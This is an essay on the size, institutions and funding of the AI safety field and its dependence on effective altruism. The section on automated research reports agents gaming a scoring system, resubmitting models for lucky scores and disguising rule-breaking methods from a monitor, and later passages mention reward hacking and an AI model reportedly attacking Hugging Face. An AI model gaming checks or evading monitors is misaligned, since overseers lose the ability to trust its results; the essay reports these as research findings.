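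The same researcher thought many Chinese groups were missing. The list has five, with 45 FTEs between them, or about 4% of the total. Chinese researchers account for a larger share of published work. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counted 6,772 English-language articles about AI safety with authors at Chinese institutions between 2019 and 2024, or 12% of the world total. American institutions had 11,829, or 21%. China's output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%. Tsinghua University produced 588 articles, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646, but the 2025 technical list includes no research group there.

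The Observatory uses a much broader definition of AI safety than the list does, so its figures do not show that the list misses most of the field. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports that the Observatory's researchers chose to include subjects such as bias as well as existential risk. The percentages imply about 56,000 articles in six years, far more than 1,100 people could have written, and many of these articles have nothing to do with catastrophe.

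Papers at the main machine learning conferences are a closer match. A 2026 analysis used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three of them by title and abstract, counting fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability separately from AI safety. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 (about 16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The analysis missed perhaps a tenth of these links, and a language model can misjudge a paper from its abstract. Even so, most of the recent growth in published safety research seems to have come from people a list of safety organisations would not include.

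This matters for separation because the unlisted researchers are presumably less likely to depend on effective altruism. Counting them would make the field larger and more independent. But many of them may work on safety because it is an interesting technical problem or because conferences now accept papers about it, so it is hard to know how many would join a movement.

### Where the people work

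Adding up the active organisations on the 2025 list gives about 1,113 FTEs. Government bodies account for 136 of them, or 12%: 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office, 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and one at a British research funding agency. Four large AI developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) account for 110, or 10%. Counting smaller companies would raise that share. For example, Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, has 29. Most of the rest work at non-profits and universities.

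So roughly a fifth of the listed people are paid by a government or a large AI company and would still have jobs if effective altruism's institutions closed. The share at companies is almost certainly too low. In March 2026 Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so she had Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people at the four companies, as she reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The 2025 list has 105 people at the first three companies and no entry for xAI.

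Hiring in the six months between the counts can't explain much of this difference. Glass.ai looked for anyone who might be making AI safe to use, including people who work on security or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. The 2025 author counted teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and judged their size partly from what they published. Anthropic has 40 FTEs by that method and 119 by Glass.ai's. The company told Olson that even 119 "materially understates" the true number, because safety work is spread across its main teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three companies gave a corrected one.

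Glass.ai's count is the only one from 2026, and it covers only companies. A review of AI safety hiring that spring found no good estimate for the whole field. Substituting 373 for the 105 on the 2025 list would bring the total to about 1,380. This total is rough because it mixes two definitions, but it shows how much the count depends on what is considered safety work inside an AI company.

### Compared with the people building AI

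The four companies in Olson's column have more than 11,000 employees, so the 373 people Glass.ai counted as working on safety are a little over 3% of the workforce, or about one for every 28 other employees. Many of those other employees sell products, run offices or draft contracts, so there must be fewer than 28 researchers making AI more capable for each safety researcher.

The number of people building AI worldwide is even less certain than the number trying to make it safe. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than 100,000 researchers were building it, which would be about 90 for every FTE in the 2025 safety count. The person who made both safety counts thought 100,000 was far too high and would include only those who advance the most capable systems. That definition could make the ratio several times smaller, but the safety count would then have to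 be narrowed in the same way, because many safety researchers do not advance their field either.

It is also unclear whether safety research is catching up with capabilities research. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and roughly 3,000 by the time of the 2025 count. One reader of the count guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than the fitted 21% for technical safety. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would double about every six years.

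By contrast, safety's share of accepted papers at the three machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Semafor reported that safety made up 2% of AI research in the Observatory's earlier study, even though the study defined safety broadly. The opposing trends are compatible if AI companies are hiring mostly for other work and publishing little of it, while university researchers are taking up safety. A rising share of papers is good evidence that academics accept the subject, but weaker evidence that the people who understand the newest systems best are spending their time on safety.

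### When AI systems do the research

All of these figures rest on the assumption that people do the work, which was safe in 2022 but is becoming less so. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct bad behaviour in other AI models. It covered ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattering the user and inventing facts, with a small open model to repair in each case.

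Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

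The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test after training has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third scores 40% instead of 57%. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

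The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

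Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted ideas without testing them, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates the best method's performance. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on deception on average across several runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. But the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one, and a good researcher allowed to experiment might have made up much of that difference.

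An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, and one person's eight-hour day costs $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the processors they used for training and the salaries of the people who built the system.

The agents still relied heavily on people. Researchers wrote the papers the agents read and built the tests that measured their success. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed one published approach. Giving an agent a human idea to start with did not change its results, which suggests that people are no longer much needed to choose between known techniques. Someone must still decide what to measure, and many of the most worrying failures have no good test. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*,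 and the later title limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a method that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might try harder.

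Headcount was already an inexact measure of research, since one excellent scientist can achieve more than ten mediocre ones, and automation makes it less exact. A laboratory with 20 people and a large budget for agents might run more experiments than one with 200 people and no such budget, so spending on computing may become a better guide to how much the field can do. The same tools also speed up work on making AI more capable. Feedback is easier to get in that work, so alignment may improve more slowly, according to the study. If agents help with both, a safety field that does twice as much research could still fall behind.

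Effective altruism's student groups and courses have mainly supplied AI safety with young researchers. The field may need fewer of them if AI agents run routine experiments, which would make separation easier. But it would still need people who can choose problems well and tell when to distrust a good score, and nobody has shown that AI safety can train enough people with that judgement on its own.

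### How large is large enough

When MacAskill called AI safety big enough in August 2023, the latest count had found 400 people. Neither he nor anyone who replied to him said what number would be enough, so the growth since then can't settle whether he was right.

AI safety is about the size of some respected research specialities, though far smaller than large industries and engineering programmes. In gravitational-wave astronomy, an established speciality, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration has roughly 1,500 members, many of whom also do other work. By contrast, Britain alone had 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, more than 600 times the worldwide figure for AI safety, and the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its height. Most of those people, however, were building or installing things.

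A speciality of that size can survive because it belongs to a large discipline. Physics departments train its students and employ its professors, which it would struggle to do alone. By this standard, AI safety is big enough to be a speciality within machine learning, as Barnes proposed, but rather small for a separate discipline. A movement needs fewer people, and AI safety's own staff and students could probably fill a conference as big as effective altruism's largest.

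The field's overlap with effective altruism may matter more than its total size. A survey of effective altruists found about 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021, of whom 450 worked on AI safety. That is more than the 400 people counted in the whole field in 2022. The two figures can't have measured quite the same thing, but they suggest that the field and effective altruism's AI wing were then largely the same people. The 2025 count did not record who was an effective altruist. If most of the 700 people added since 2022 have no connection with the movement, AI safety is much more ready to become a separate field than if they came through the same student groups and courses as their predecessors.

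## Whether AI safety has the institutions of an established field

No matter how many people work on AI safety, the field will depend on effective altruism as long as the movement trains them, publishes their work and creates their jobs. Universities, conferences and governments usually last longer than one donor's interest, and they can take over these tasks.

### What makes a field established

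*What Are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six characteristics of a discipline. Its members share a subject of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories that organise this knowledge, a technical vocabulary and suitable methods. They also have institutions, such as university courses, departments and professional associations. Krishnan suggests that institutions may matter most, because without them a discipline cannot train its next generation. Hammarfelt, who reviewed the literature on disciplines for the International Society for Knowledge Organization, adds control over journals and conferences, and recognition from outsiders.

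A field can be well established without passing all these tests. English literature has no agreed method, and astronomy might not meet a strict definition that Hammarfelt discusses, because most universities don't have an astronomy department.

In 2005, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed that new intellectual movements are more likely to succeed when they have high-status supporters who are unhappy with the prevailing ideas, access to money and jobs, places to meet possible recruits, and a way of presenting their ideas that appeals to people in existing fields. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, interviewed Frickel about the theory in MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), so people worried about AI were studying how fields form when their own had barely formed. If the theory is right, AI safety's reliance on effective altruism's donors and student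 groups was normal, since someone usually has to supply a new movement with money and places to recruit. But Frickel and Gross also held that such movements last for a limited time, so a successful one should eventually need less special support.

AI safety has a recognisable set of problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of its technical agenda to five problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out in 2016. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as when Karnofsky's imaginary system tampers with its own sensor. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check.

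Researchers agree less about methods. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a method can become popular because a few funders like it, so its popularity is poor evidence that the field has settled on it.

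### Conferences and forums

In 2021 AI safety had no conference of its own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described it as a nascent research community that held workshops and panels at larger AI conferences. Those conferences now include safety papers in their main programmes, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has added a conference track for alignment. Effective altruists did not start these conferences, and the conferences would continue without them. Most of the recent safety papers have no traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

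Much of the work on catastrophic risk still appears elsewhere, particularly on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. These forums came out of the rationalist community and would be hard to replace if their regular writers left. Even researchers with jobs in alignment must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

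David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to publish there.

AI safety researchers have some reason to say they lack time for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when the best models change so quickly. Peer review in computer science is also working badly, and the organisers of one major conference have condemned reviewers for having ChatGPT do their reviews. Researchers throughout machine learning post their papers online before review and have largely given up on journals, so doing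 the same should not count against AI safety.

But researchers who talk only to their colleagues are unlikely to hear that their whole project is mistaken. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and then rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming" by AI systems could repeat the mistake of attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when scientists were too ready to see the result they hoped for. They pointed out that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers claiming to have found scheming. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

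Safety researchers at AI companies do not need effective altruism for funding or readers, but their employers can stop anyone outside the company from reading their work. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish might not start a project at all.

### Universities and professional bodies

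The Future of Life Institute lists academics who work on existential safety, including professors at Oxford, Princeton, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The list is partly out of date, since it still has Krueger at Cambridge, and the institute has an interest in making it long. Even so, AI safety researchers do hold university posts. Most of these academics teach ordinary computer science or engineering students, and their salaries would continue if effective altruism's institutions closed.

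Specialised centres are less secure, partly because they often rely on grants that funders must keep renewing. Stuart Russell, for example, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with help from Open Philanthropy. A university can also withdraw its support, as Oxford did when it closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

Many students are interested in AI safety, which the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra called a "super, super hot topic" in academia. But few universities can afford to train the largest models, and a doctoral student in computer science typically receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities also don't produce their own AI safety graduates, so by Krishnan's test the field cannot yet reproduce itself. Students usually take a degree in another subject, then learn about safety from a supervisor or on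 one of the fellowships that effective altruist donors largely fund.

AI safety also lacks a strong professional body. The closest equivalent is probably the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in 2025 and whose members work on ethics as well as safety. It does not license researchers and cannot bar anyone from practising for misconduct. Physicists don't need a licence either, but accountants and other people who inspect companies on the public's behalf usually do, and some AI safety researchers now do that kind of work. According to Transformer, it is hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at an AI company. The magazine's sources thought people generally handled these relationships in good faith, but an established profession would have rules about them.

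### Government institutes and audit laws

Governments have created some of the jobs that depend least on effective altruism. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a government task force, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It examines leading AI models before release and offers over £15 million in research grants. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

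People dispute how much effective altruists had to do with the institute's creation. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that AI ethics researchers complained that year that people concerned with alignment had got sympathisers into influential positions and shaped governments' responses to AI. The institute's leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chair is a technology investor. Taxpayers now fund the institute, whatever they think of effective altruism. Without the movement, it might have fewer good applicants and less outside research to draw on, but it would keep its budget.

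Public funding has its own risks. The Biden administration set up an American counterpart to the British institute, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, while estimates of the British institute's budget range from almost six to about eight times that. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. By November the centre had no permanent director, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are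 Reporting*, 2026).

The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center with support from effective altruist donors. So the movement helped supply the centre with expertise, but it could not protect it from the president. Congress might do so, as a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Until such a bill passes, American safety researchers who move from philanthropy to government will depend on a president who might lose interest, just as a donor might.

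At the 2023 summit in Britain, governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, owes his scientific standing to his pioneering work on deep learning, not to effective altruism. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered privacy and jobs as well as loss of control. The report cannot make researchers agree, but it gives officials a source of information other than the Forum and company press releases.

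Legal requirements can create more lasting demand than an official's interest can. Illinois's audit requirement for large AI developers and California's registry of auditors both create work for people who can assess AI systems. Companies subject to an audit requirement have to pay for the audit even if no philanthropist cares about the result. These laws would remain in force if effective altruism disappeared, no matter who first argued for them.

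However, the law does not supply competent auditors. The organisations with the most relevant experience include non-profits from the AI safety community, such as METR. Accounting and computer security firms will probably compete with them if the work pays well enough. A public register could also set a minimum standard for auditors, which is part of what a professional body does. If the standard is low, companies can choose the least demanding auditor on the register.

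### How the movement reaches people who never joined

People can take on much of a movement's outlook from its institutions without joining it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began to study this in spring 2022 and published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in *First Monday* in 2024. They identified the research, fellowships, community groups and institutions that AI safety's funders were supporting, then described what the money had produced. The term "epistemic culture", which they took from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, refers to the practices by which a community produces and passes on knowledge.

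The researchers examined online forums and careers advice together because both draw people into the community. People also publish on the forums, and their writing influences who joins and which ideas newcomers take seriously.

The researchers next looked at forecasting. Organisations hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If a model reaches it early, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is developing too fast for safety work to keep up, and a reason to spend more on safety. The researchers also studied the field's technical papers and its prize competitions, which offered up to $1 million in total for code or papers. Organisers increasingly held these competitions at academic computer science conferences to bring AI safety into the mainstream. Some safety papers at ordinary conferences may therefore exist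 partly because of the movement's donors, even if their authors were never involved in the movement.

By 2023, Ahmed had noticed that a growing number of people without ties to effective altruism were entering AI safety. They still have to pass through these institutions. A student with no interest in moral philosophy might get a fellowship from an effective altruist donor and then enter a competition whose judges decide which problems matter. Ahmed asked whether this could produce an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest.

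This is a plausible account of how the influence spreads, but a descriptive study cannot measure how far it has spread. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to explore neighbouring communities in depth, so their work does not establish that AI safety is unusually closed. They began their research while Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was spending heavily and published well after it collapsed. In her account of the research, Ahmed describes existential risk as a worry about the world hundreds of years from now, but many people in AI safety expect the danger within their lifetimes.

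Early reaction on LessWrong was not very helpful. One commenter found the introduction hard to read and could not work out its main point. A more substantial reply, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, came in July 2026. It accepts that a community which relies on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture, and notes that Ahmed and colleagues did not propose any standards for research. It offers a code of conduct that would require researchers to document their methods, share their materials publicly and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. An outsider could then check a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it. AI safety has no professional body to enforce such a code, but funders and conference organisers could make it a condition of their support.

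Some people in the field share the worry. Eric Drexler, who has studied advanced AI for many years, thinks AI safety researchers have mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. He objects to the assumption that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Animals struggle to survive because evolution favoured those that did, but AI systems did not evolve that way. Other researchers would reply that a system might resist being switched off because it could not finish its task otherwise. The question deserves debate, and Drexler thinks the field has too often taken the answer for granted.

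### The divide between ethics and alignment

Researchers who study present harms such as discrimination often disagree sharply with those who study catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They mapped collaborations among people who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers.

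About 83% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, compared with about half if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to side. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but against each side separately. A few people account for most of the connections between the two sides, and 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them.

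AI safety is therefore only slightly more closed than AI ethics, which effective altruists did not build. This makes it harder to blame the movement for all of AI safety's insularity, some of which may come from researchers specialising. The keywords also make the two sides look more distinct than they are, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both lists.

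AI ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming, and helps companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. Alignment researchers answer that their critics tend to mock the risk without disproving it, and some engineers find that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* suggests that the main disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. In 2023, people on the ethics side generally thought the chance was negligible for the foreseeable future. That position has been harder to hold since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack fell far short of extinction, and someone can take it seriously as a failure of control without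 accepting the rest of the argument for extinction risk.

Many people fit neither camp. Some fear both discrimination and loss of control, and others on the political left and right take the risk of extinction seriously for their own reasons. Much AI ethics research already counts as AI safety under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. Adopting that definition would immediately make the field larger and less dependent on effective altruism, without changing any researcher's salary, colleagues or opinions.

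### Tegmark's two camps

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic also disagree about whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides them into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who do not want to race at all. Members of the first camp typically say somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be their own company or country. The second camp thinks it could escape control or leave humanity powerless, whoever builds it. Tegmark says the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while the second wants binding standards like those for new medicines.

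Both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025, Tegmark's institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. Refusing to sign is weak evidence of what a person believes, though, since one company employee told Tegmark he would have signed if he had not feared for his career, and others may have disliked the wording.

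Effective altruists are on both sides of this dispute. One critic largely stopped calling himself an effective altruist because he thought most of the movement's money and influence favoured the race. In a Forum poll that drew 39 votes, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some kind of pause now and 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed a particular threshold. Only 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory. The critic fairly objected that the poll had missed the large donors and the heads of the main organisations. Either way, AI safety would still have this dispute if it separated from effective altruism.

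Some alignment researchers think disagreements like these show that their field is young. They call it "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a science without agreed problems and standards. But Hammarfelt points out that many established disciplines contain several competing paradigms. Psychology became badly fragmented after taking in subjects such as personality and motivation before it had contributed much to them, yet universities everywhere have psychology departments.

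Tegmark's dispute is weak evidence of the field's maturity or immaturity, because it is mostly about what society should do. Physicists quarrelled bitterly over whether to build the hydrogen bomb without needing to disagree about physics. The dispute between ethics and alignment researchers is harder to resolve, because they disagree about how likely the main danger is and have not settled on what evidence would change their minds. Researchers in a more mature field would still have this argument, but they would have better ways of making progress on it.

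### Part of machine learning or a separate discipline

Barnes wanted AI safety to grow within machine learning, and effective altruists have given a practical reason for this. In a discussion of how the movement recruits, one of them warned that a separate discipline could end up like cybersecurity, where engineers would build dangerous systems while safety specialists looked on in horror and patched only the most obvious problems. Another participant agreed that safety research is useless unless developers apply it to their systems, and thought developers would be more willing to apply it if they stopped seeing AI safety as a strange idea from effective altruists and rationalists.

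The warning is a good one, although separate departments may not be the main reason so much software is insecure. Software companies can often sell flawed products without paying for the damage, and they would be tempted to do so even if every programmer had studied security. Similarly, an AI company could employ excellent safety researchers on every team and still release a model too soon because a competitor was about to release one.

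Putting all safety work inside machine learning would also leave much of it inside companies, and people outside those companies need to be able to check their claims. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

Other industries combine internal safety work with outside testing. Carmakers employ engineers to make cars safer, and the American road safety regulator crash-tests the finished cars. The Associated Press contrasts this with AI, where the industry has largely policed itself. Research on safer training methods probably belongs in machine learning, close to the people who train the models. Testing and auditing need more independence, and perhaps a profession with its own qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest.

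AI safety research is more developed than the field's independent checks. Neither the British institute nor the American centre has direct regulatory powers, and no American company is legally required to act on the centre's advice. Non-profits therefore do much of the outside testing. METR, one of the best known, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and the AI companies whose models it evaluates.

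## Who pays for AI safety work

Governments fund their institutes from taxes and AI companies pay their own safety teams, but METR and most other independent groups rely on donations. The estimates in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million in donations for AI safety in 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
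|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $63 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,793 million |

The figures in the table are best guesses. The estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double what it moved in the first half of 2026. Two of the smaller funders have only one annual figure, so the table uses it for both years. Some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

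A bigger problem is that donors often promise several years' money at once. A total of $1.8 billion would be about $1.6 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount, far more than they could sensibly spend in a year. The total is therefore what donors are committing in 2026, some of which researchers will spend in 2027 and 2028.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the donations in 2025 and will probably supply about 56% in 2026. Its own figures differ slightly from the digest's. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Those categories may leave out some policy grants, while the digest counted every public grant from two of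 Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also covers catastrophes unrelated to AI. For technical research alone, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

Coefficient did not foresee how fast its AI giving would grow. In a March 2026 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that this giving might not increase dramatically during the year. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Its staff had come to think transformative AI might arrive within a few years. They also expected a wave of new donors, and an organisation needs time to hire and plan before it can use a large gift well.

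Coefficient's staff now make decisions much faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, wanted to found an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million twelve days after first talking to him. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

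Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly to show other donors that they could join, according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). For most of its history it had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. People also confused it with better-known organisations, including OpenAI. The word "open" had partly referred to an unusual degree of transparency that the organisation gave up as it grew, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert.

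Coefficient's staff told effective altruists that the relationship had not changed. They still saw the movement as a community that shared many of their goals, and they would go on funding CEA. The new name might still look like an attempt to escape an awkward association, since neither of Coefficient's two public announcements mentions effective altruism. But Coefficient Giving (2025) says it still chooses causes by the movement's three standard tests. Ten months later, *Open Thread 451* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, still called it "a giant effective altruist funder".

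A less conspicuous change may matter more for separation. Coefficient turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, and it split a programme that had paid for both AI safety recruitment and building the effective altruism movement. The same staff still do the work, but the money now comes from two funds, so someone who worries about AI and dislikes effective altruism can fund the recruitment without funding the movement. It is unclear how many such people there are. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, but its best-known joint funds are for lead poisoning and economic growth.

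AI safety relies for money less on effective altruism's institutions than on the couple who also fund those institutions. Coefficient could outlast the movement's other institutions, but if Coefficient closed, both AI safety and effective altruism would lose their main donor.

### The smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants worth $35 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. By its latest estimate, it gives about $3 million a year, less than in earlier years. Manifund lets "regrantors" make grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days.

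These funds matter more to newcomers than their totals suggest. Manifund's average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, compared with about $1.8 million at Coefficient. A funder that prefers to build institutions is little help to a researcher who wants six months' salary to test an idea.

In 2023, EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and its employees chaired both. The chairs agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its ordinary support with a temporary offer to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit.

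The reasoning was sensible, because an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down gained little from a second opinion if the same people gave it. But under matching, the largest donor still provides two-thirds of the money, and the Long-Term Future Fund now accounts for about 0.2% of expected donations. Newer funds have not always found new donors either. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026 and expects to give away $20 million in its first year, got its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

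### A comparison with global health

A commenter on Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021. That was about 0.6% of that year's nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health, but the comparison overstates their share because the $400 million included work outside health. Another commenter pointed to more than $100 billion of other development aid, which would lower the share to about 0.2%, and to over $1 trillion that poorer countries spend on their own development and welfare.

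Effective altruism's share of AI safety donations depends on which donors count as effective altruists. A narrow definition might include Coefficient, Longview (which Coefficient supported early on) and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they should give about $1.35 billion in 2026, or 75% of donations. A broad definition could include everyone except the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. That raises the share to 85%, though Tallinn and some of the other donors this adds are at least as close to the rationalists.

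Public money doesn't change the result much. The British and American institutes' budgets total about $100 million a year. The European Union's AI Office and other public bodies might bring that to $200 million.

Estimating company spending takes more guesswork. Berger's letter says that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If each of the 373 people in Glass.ai's count costs $1 million to $3 million a year, their four employers spend about $370 million to $1.1 billion a year on them, excluding computing.

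| What counts as spending on AI safety in 2026 | Total | Effective altruists' share |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $1.8 billion | 75–85% |
| Donations and government budgets | $1.9–2.0 billion | 68–80% |
| Donations, government budgets and company safety staff | $2.3–3.1 billion | 43–67% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the commenter's figure. Development assistance includes governments' aid but leaves out what poorer countries spend on their own hospitals, and an AI company that makes its own products safer is more like a health ministry than a donor. By that comparison, effective altruists' share is more than a hundred times larger in AI safety than in global health.

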